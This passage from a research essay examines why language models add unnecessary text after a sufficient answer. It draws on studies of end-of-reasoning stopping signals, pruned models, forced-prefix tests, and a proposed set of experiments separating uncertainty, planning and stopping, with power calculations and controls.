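A smaller annotation of SmolLM2 compares 24 answers from each variant. Stopping failures, alone or mixed with planning failures, appeared in 15 of the anti-underanswering variant's answers and four of the baseline's. Planning failures, alone or mixed with stopping failures, appeared in eight and five, respectively. In this model, training against under-answering seems to have affected the end of the answer more than the beginning.

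### Stop signals in reasoning models

Reasoning models make stopping easier to study because they produce a special token when they finish their working and begin the answer. A model can keep checking its work after it has what it needs, much as it can add travel advice to an answer that is already sufficient, although the extra text is different and the end-of-reasoning token is not the EOS token.

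Brown and colleagues trained this token directly. They took recorded reasoning traces and asked the model for a short answer at up to 40 points in each one. They counted an answer as stable once it and all later answers matched the final one. In a problem about a pie chart, Qwen3-4B had the correct answer, 107 degrees, after 1,235 tokens, but later changed it to 106 and back again. The answer became stable only at 1,573 tokens.

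Training then raised the probability of the end-of-reasoning token at points where the answer was stable and lowered it at earlier points. A penalty kept the model's other predictions close to their original values. On MATH-500, average output fell from 4,829 tokens to 2,904, while accuracy fell from 95.23% to 94.73%.

The researchers compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same traces, cut off at the first stable answer. A stronger version of their method and ordinary fine-tuning both produced about 2,350 tokens per response, but accuracy was 93.61% with their method and 87.45% with ordinary fine-tuning. Teaching the stopping decision separately therefore worked better than training the model to imitate shorter texts. Without the penalty, a model trained with their method repeated the end-of-reasoning token or failed to give a final answer, and accuracy fell to 0.03%.

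In a separate check of Qwen3-4B before this training, 87.8% of traces contained a correct answer that stayed the same at every later check. That answer first appeared a median of 21.1% of the way through, so the model wrote most of a typical trace after its answer had stopped changing. The model may still have been uncertain during that time, because a stable answer is easy to identify only in hindsight. When a model has just found 107 degrees, nothing yet shows that its next check will agree. An answer can also remain the most likely one while the model gives it only a modest probability.

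In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) lined up 3,200 reasoning traces at the point where the answer first appears and found that average confidence, based on token probabilities, changed sharply around that point. The change was hard to see in any single trace, so they trained a small classifier on the model's final-layer hidden states to detect when the answer had appeared, and used it to end the reasoning early. This shortened the traces by an average of 14% to 55%, depending on the benchmark.

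These results show that developers can train a model to stop without teaching it new facts, and that its hidden states contain information about when to stop. They don't show that a chat model has a similar signal for when it has satisfied a user's request. That point is much easier to define for a mathematics problem, which has one final answer.

### What a supplied answer leaves open

A model may respond differently to a forced prefix than to text it generated itself. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, found an example in pruned reasoning models. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to reduce the computation needed to run it. They replayed correct traces from the original 7B model through pruned copies. Copies with up to 60% of their weights removed gave the end-of-reasoning token a probability above 0.92 at the point where the original had stopped.

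When the pruned copies wrote their own traces, they often failed to reach such a point. On problems the original model had solved, the share of responses with unfinished reasoning rose from 3.8% at 50% pruning to 16.8% at 60%. At 60% pruning, about 41% of the unfinished traces already contained the correct answer. If these models had been tested only on supplied text, they would have appeared able to stop.

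The error could be in the opposite direction in a chat model. A variant that normally writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra" might continue after a bare "Canberra" because its own answers never look like that. The minimal-boundary variant learned from short, sufficient answers, so the prefixes would have been more familiar to it than to the anti-underanswering variant, which may explain part of the difference between the two variants.

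The model may also continue because the supplied answer is shorter than the answers it was trained on. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compared neural networks trained to predict the EOS token with otherwise identical networks that weren't, and found that the ones trained to predict it kept track of how much text they had produced. A chat model whose training targets usually end after about 40 characters may therefore continue after "Canberra" because it has written only one word. The anti-underanswering targets were longer, which could have caused some of that variant's persistence.

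A forced prefix also doesn't remove a plan the model may have formed earlier. The model processes the user's request before it reaches the supplied answer, and its hidden states may already make a reply that ends with an offer of help more likely. The model could then be completing an early plan rather than failing to stop. The test shows that surplus text comes after a sufficient answer, but not when the model became likely to write it.

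Doubt could also keep a model writing. The model could be unsure which city is Australia's capital, or it could be certain of Canberra but unsure whether one word is enough for this user. The second doubt matters for a variant trained to avoid saying too little.

A simple calculation shows how training and doubt could work together. Let $q$ be the probability that the present answer is sufficient, $a$ the cost of leaving something out and $b$ the cost of unnecessary text. Stopping has an expected cost of $(1-q)a$, and continuing has an expected cost of $qb$ if the extra text supplies whatever was missing. Stopping is then better only when

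$$q > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If training penalizes omissions and surplus text equally, the answer should end once it is more likely than not to be sufficient. If training penalizes omissions four times as heavily, the answer should end only once the probability that it is sufficient exceeds 0.8. A model that followed this rule and estimated that probability at 70% would stop in the first case and continue in the second, although its uncertainty was the same in both.

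Doubt does not seem to fully explain the repetition in the pruned reasoning models. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much more likely each model was to write a new step than to repeat its previous paragraph. In one 7B model, removing 70% of the weights reduced this gap by about two-thirds, while token entropy fell slightly, from 1.55 to 1.44. In another, entropy rose from 1.03 to 1.60 as the gap narrowed. The tendency to repeat therefore didn't depend on a rise in token entropy, though token entropy is an imperfect measure of doubt about the answer.

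Han's 7B result also suggests that uncertainty has little effect on when the model ends an answer. The anti-underanswering variant kept writing after 97 of 100 answers that were already sufficient. Uncertainty could explain this only if the variant was unsure about nearly all of them, or if training had made it require so much confidence to stop that almost no answer could qualify. In the second case, the model would write extra text whether it was fairly sure or very unsure.

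## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Han changed what a model had learned to write, and Zhang and colleagues compared answers that differed in certainty. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher has to change a model's certainty, its plan and its stopping separately, and measure how much surplus text remains each time. The explanations predict different results for four interventions:

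| Explanation | Give the model the answer | Force a sufficient prefix | Steer the length estimate down | Train stopping directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty compensation | Surplus falls sharply | Surplus remains only where the model doubts the prefix | Surplus falls only if doubt acts through the plan | Surplus falls, but uncertain questions still get more of it |
| Planning overshoot | Little change | Most of the surplus disappears | Surplus before the answer falls | Little change before the answer |
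| Stopping persistence | Little change | Surplus remains | Little change | Surplus after the answer falls |

The predictions about steering assume that the researcher changes the length estimate only at the end of the prompt, rather than at every token as Merzouk and colleagues did. A proper test also needs a control that steers equally strongly in a random direction, and a check that the shortened answers are still correct.

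Training a model to stop will shorten unnecessary text at the end of its answers, whatever the cause of that text, so a drop in average answer length is not evidence against uncertainty compensation. The experiment should therefore test whether the model still writes more on questions where it is unsure.

### Changing certainty while keeping the question

The central experiment asks the same question with different evidence. Take "In which year did Canberra get its name?" and a small model that hesitates between 1913, the correct year, and 1927, when parliament moved there. Every prompt contains two short notes and asks for the single most likely year:

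- With evidence supplied, both notes give 1913.
- With evidence withheld, both notes give facts about Canberra that don't help.
- With evidence contradicted, one note gives 1913 and the other 1927.

A single false note would be a poor way to create doubt, because it might make the model confidently wrong. Asking for the most likely year also matters, because otherwise a good answer to the contradictory notes might have to mention the disagreement, and some of the extra text would be necessary.

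In half of the runs, the model writes freely. In the other half, the researcher starts the reply with "1913." and records what the model adds, as in the forced-prefix test. The prefix fixes how the reply begins, but the model's certainty may still vary. For example, after contradictory notes, the model could follow "1913." with a sentence about 1927.

The researcher has to check that the notes changed the model's certainty before the long answer begins, because writing can settle an initial doubt. One way is to begin the reply with "Year:", sample 20 short completions and calculate their semantic entropy. Twenty completions of "1913" give 0 bits, and an even split between 1913 and 1927 gives 1 bit. If the supplied and contradictory notes give the same entropy, the manipulation has failed, and a difference in length can't be attributed to answer uncertainty.

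Resampling can make a model look certain when it consistently declines to answer. In a pilot experiment in *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026), Mistral-7B answered one forecasting question with "cannot be determined" in all 15 runs, so its answers showed no disagreement. When asked for 47 × 83, which is 3,901, it gave answers such as 3,861, 3,867 and 3,927 and was right once in 15 runs. Judged by disagreement alone, the model would seem certain about the forecast and uncertain about the multiplication. Researchers should therefore count replies such as "I don't know" separately rather than as agreement on an answer.

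The outcome is the reply's surplus length over the minimum sufficient answer, "1913". The reply "1913, although one note says 1927" has a surplus of 29 characters. The reply "1927" has none, but it is wrong, so the researcher has to score correctness separately.

### What the results might look like

These are invented averages for the surplus, in characters, under four different processes:

| Process | Free writing, evidence supplied | Free writing, evidence contradicted | After the prefix, evidence supplied | After the prefix, evidence contradicted |
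|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty compensation, acting when the model could stop | 10 | 70 | 10 | 65 |
| Planning overshoot | 70 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Stopping persistence | 70 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| Uncertainty compensation, acting through the plan | 10 | 70 | 10 | 15 |

If doubt makes stopping less likely, contradictory notes would add 60 characters in free writing and 55 after the prefix. Under planning overshoot, the notes would make no difference, and the prefix would remove most of the surplus because the answer comes first. Under stopping persistence, neither the notes nor the prefix would change the length much.

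In the mixed case, where doubt affects length through the plan, contradictory notes again add 60 characters in free writing, but only 5 after the prefix. Measuring only free writing could not distinguish this case from one where doubt delays stopping.

Real results would probably be less clear-cut. For example, averages of 40, 70, 35 and 40 characters, in the order of the table, would suggest that the model usually adds about 35 characters out of habit after a sufficient answer, and that doubt adds another 30 in free writing, mostly through the plan.

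The condition with no useful evidence is also needed because contradictory notes give the model something extra to write about, the contradiction itself. If withholding evidence produced the same semantic entropy as contradicting it but no additional text, the model would be writing longer answers to contradictory notes to describe the disagreement, and uncertainty alone would not explain the extra length.

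### Tracing doubt through the plan

A small surplus after the prefix fits the idea that doubt acts through the plan but doesn't prove it. The prefix might also make the model more certain, since a model that has apparently just written "1913" may favour 1913 from then on.

Activation patching is a more direct test. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies part of the hidden state from one run into the other. Merzouk and colleagues name patching as one way to find out whether a model uses its length estimate.

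Here, the researcher would run the model on the contradictory notes but replace its length estimate at the end of the prompt with the one from the run with supplied evidence. Let $E(e, \ell)$ be the average surplus with evidence $e$ and length estimate $\ell$, where $c$ stands for contradicted and $s$ for supplied. The effect of doubt then splits into two parts:

$$E(c, \ell_c) - E(s, \ell_s) = \underbrace{E(c, \ell_c) - E(c, \ell_s)}_{\text{through the plan}} + \underbrace{E(c, \ell_s) - E(s, \ell_s)}_{\text{by other routes}}$$

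Suppose the surplus is 70 characters with contradictory notes, 10 with supplied evidence, and 20 with contradictory notes and the estimate replaced. Doubt would then add 60 characters. Replacing the estimate removes 50 of these, so those 50 would come through the plan and the other 10 by other routes.

The calculation is valid only if the patch doesn't change the model's doubt. It might, because the length estimate jumps at "Wait", a word that often goes with second thoughts, so the same part of the hidden state may carry some of the doubt. To check, the researcher can sample the 20 short completions again after the patch. If they still split between 1913 and 1927, the doubt remains and the patch has changed only the plan. If all 20 now give 1913, the patch has removed the doubt, and the shorter answer can't show how doubt lengthened the original.

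The reverse patch copies the length estimate from the contradictory run into the run with supplied evidence. This should lengthen the answer even though the model is not uncertain about it.

Stopping is harder to isolate, because any extra sentence after the answer means the model didn't stop, whatever the cause. Suppose the probability of stopping after "1913." is 0.6 with supplied evidence and 0.2 with contradictory notes. The drop would show where doubt takes effect, but an early plan for a longer reply could have caused it. If replacing the model's length estimate restores the probability to 0.6, the plan was responsible, but if the probability stays at 0.2, doubt affects stopping in some other way. The same test would help explain why Han's 7B variant usually continued after a sufficient prefix, since it may have already planned a fuller reply.

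### Controls

Every question should appear in every condition, so that an awkward topic or a long name can't be responsible for a difference between them.

The prompts also need to be the same length. When Merzouk and colleagues predicted Llama-3.1-8B's answer lengths on GSM8K, predictions based only on prompt-length features achieved more than a third of the probe's improvement over guessing the median. The example above therefore has two notes in every condition. The researcher should also match the notes in length and alternate their order, in case the last note has more influence on the model's answer.

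Experiments that change the training need targets of equal length. One way to get them is to put the same sentences in a different order. One set of targets would give some background before the year, and a second set would give it after. Only the second set would teach the model to continue after a sufficient answer. Reusing the sentences also reduces the risk, which Han raises, that rewritten targets will differ in quality.

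A third training set could contain answers as long as those in the other sets, but to questions that require answers that long. If a model trained on it also padded its answers to simple questions, it would have learned to write at length in general, rather than to add unnecessary background.

A total character count doesn't show what kind of text is surplus. Caveats, alternative answers and offers of extra help need separate codes, because only some of them are plausible responses to doubt. In an example from Braun and colleagues, Qwen3.5 is asked how many issues a biweekly newsletter publishes in a year. It divides 52 weeks by 2 to get 26, then notes that the answer would be 104 if the newsletter came out twice a week. The note is a useful alternative answer, since "biweekly" can mean either every two weeks or twice a week. A tip of the same length on scheduling newsletters would be extra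 help.

In one of Han's tests, the variant trained not to under-answer averaged 65.17 Chinese characters when the user asked for no added caution, compared with 24.00 for the baseline. When the user asked for no extra help, the averages were 58.67 and 24.00. Length alone doesn't show whether the variant ignored each request or dropped the caution and added something else. People who code the text should not know which condition an answer came from, because a coder who expects doubt may be quicker to find it.

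### Assigned length and realised length

Sorting answers by the length a model happened to write can reverse a result, even in a large experiment. Bogdan tested whether instructions to reason for longer make models worse at questions with no settled answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 45 questions five times under each of five instructions, producing 7,875 responses. The instructions ranged from answering directly to reasoning in about 15 steps or without a limit.

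The correct choice was "cannot be determined" for 31 of the questions, such as forecasts of one-off events. The other 14 were arithmetic and probability questions with definite answers. Accuracy on the unanswerable questions was 77.1% with a direct answer and averaged 64.4% under the four instructions to reason. Accuracy on the other questions fell by only 1.7 percentage points.

The main analysis compared the effect of the instruction to reason on accuracy for unanswerable questions with its effect for the rest. The difference was −0.69 on a log-odds scale, so reasoning did more harm on unanswerable questions. When the analysis used the number of steps the model actually wrote instead of the instruction, the estimate became +0.42, with a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.56. By this measure, longer reasoning seemed relatively good for unanswerable questions.

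Such a reversal can happen because a model's own behaviour affects how much it writes. Suppose half of its attempts at a question are careful and half are careless:

| Attempt | Steps, short instruction | Accuracy, short instruction | Steps, long instruction | Accuracy, long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2 | 50% | 6 | 40% |
| Careful | 6 | 80% | 10 | 70% |

The long instruction lowers accuracy by 10 points for both kinds of attempt. But if a researcher ignores the instruction and groups the attempts by number of steps, accuracy rises from 50% at two steps to 60% at six and 70% at ten, because careful attempts take more steps.

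Bogdan dealt with this by using only the variation in steps that the instructions caused, and the estimate became negative again, at −0.53 (−0.86 to −0.20). This method assumes that an instruction affects accuracy only through the number of steps, which is doubtful here. The instruction to use 15 steps also told the model to consider multiple angles, which could discourage the answer "cannot be determined". The estimate based on written steps was also fragile. Counting paragraphs instead of sentences changed it from +0.42 to −0.39.

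The study has other limits:

- Although the preprint calls the reasoning length randomly assigned, every question received every instruction. The comparison is still fair, since the same questions appear under each one.
- The effect was clear in the three Qwen models. It was uncertain in GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral-7B, and Phi-3.5 showed the opposite.
- "Cannot be determined" was the correct choice for every unanswerable question. An instruction that made models avoid this choice in general would look like a loss of accuracy, and questions with numerical answers can't rule that out.
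- The preprint cites good agreement between its step counter and human coding, but the validation it describes compared the counter with another language model. The human check was still only planned.
- The outcome was accuracy, so the study doesn't show why models pad their answers.

Han's uncertainty probe has the same problem. The entropy difference changed direction depending on whether the 24 answers were sorted by length or by prompt. In the experiment with the notes, the researcher should therefore group answers by the evidence in the prompt. Dropping very long answers or matching the groups on length would bring the problem back.

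### How many questions are enough

Twenty-four answers are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With $n$ answers in each of two separate groups, the smallest difference that meets this standard is about

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

where $d$ is in standard deviations. With 12 answers per group, the formula gives 1.14, and an exact calculation for such small groups gives about 1.2. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, which is still a respectable effect, a test of this size would find it only about one time in five. Han doesn't report the standard deviation of entropy, so there is no way to place the difference of 0.848 between the shorter and longer answers on this scale.

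Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between separate groups takes about 64 answers per group, and detecting a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 390. Using the same questions in both conditions can greatly reduce the number needed. If the surpluses for each question have a correlation of 0.7 between conditions, about 120 questions are enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation.

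Testing whether the prefix changes the effect of doubt takes about twice as many questions, or 240, for an effect of the same size, because the researcher has to compare two differences, each with its own random error. These figures are rough because surplus length is often zero and occasionally very large. A short pilot would give better estimates of the variation.

Experiments need many different questions, because repeating the same ones only makes the results for those questions more precise. Bogdan's 7,875 responses came from only 45 questions. In the main analysis, the probability that reasoning did more harm on unanswerable questions rounded to 1.000. When a further analysis allowed the effect of the instruction to vary from question to question, that probability fell to 0.935, just below the preset threshold of 0.95.

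### Changing uncertainty inside the model

Notes in the prompt change the text the model reads as well as its certainty. Interventions on the model itself can leave the prompt unchanged, but each may also affect something other than certainty.

When Braun and colleagues steer a model towards doubt, they scale the push to the size of the hidden state:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda \lVert h \rVert u,$$

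where $h$ is the hidden state, $u$ is the direction associated with doubt, with a length of 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. At $\lambda = 0.08$, the push is 8% as large as the hidden state itself. They have separate directions for ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. This could help to separate doubt about what the user means from doubt about the answer.

Varying the timing of the push would be even more useful. In examples with Qwen3.5, the researchers applied it either while the model read the question or during a stretch of 50 tokens in its reasoning, which left everything before that stretch unchanged. A push during the question could affect the plan, but one that began just after "1913." could affect only what followed, so any extra surplus from the later push would show that doubt can delay stopping without an earlier plan. The published demonstrations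 are individual examples from one model, so a researcher would need to repeat them on many questions and count the surplus.

Steering might also change only the wording. The directions come from words for doubt and certainty, so steering could produce "perhaps" and "it is unclear" while the model still assigned 1913 as high a probability as before. The 20 short completions would show this, because they would all still give 1913. The steering may also be unnaturally strong. When Braun and colleagues translated the hidden states at the end of ordinary reasoning into words, uncertainty terms were among the 15 most likely in at most 0.1% of cases.

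Training a model to sound unsure would be a poor substitute. Han tried to train a contrast between deferential, uncertain replies and decisive ones, but prompting alone changed the style a great deal, and the training did not produce stable behavior.

Another experiment would change whether the model recognises a name. If its hidden states contain a feature that marks familiar names, a researcher could suppress that feature while the model reads "Canberra" and see whether the answer gets longer. This would approximate missing knowledge without changing the prompt. But recognising a city is not the same as knowing when it got its name. The intervention might also make the model refuse to answer, which would shorten the reply and hide any tendency to pad.

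Fine-tuning can change a model's knowledge more directly. A researcher could invent 200 facts, such as the opening years of fictional libraries, divide them into two sets, and train one copy of the model on each set. Both copies would then answer questions about all 200 facts. Each fact would be one that only one copy had learned, so if the copies gave longer answers about the facts they hadn't learned, neither the difficulty of the questions nor a general difference between the copies could explain it.

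The training texts should be ordinary statements, not questions with answers, because answers would also teach the model how long a reply should be. Even then, fine-tuning could weaken the model's existing tendency to end its answers, or teach it to state invented facts with confidence. A third copy of the model, trained on equally long texts about unrelated topics, would show how much fine-tuning alone changes answer length.
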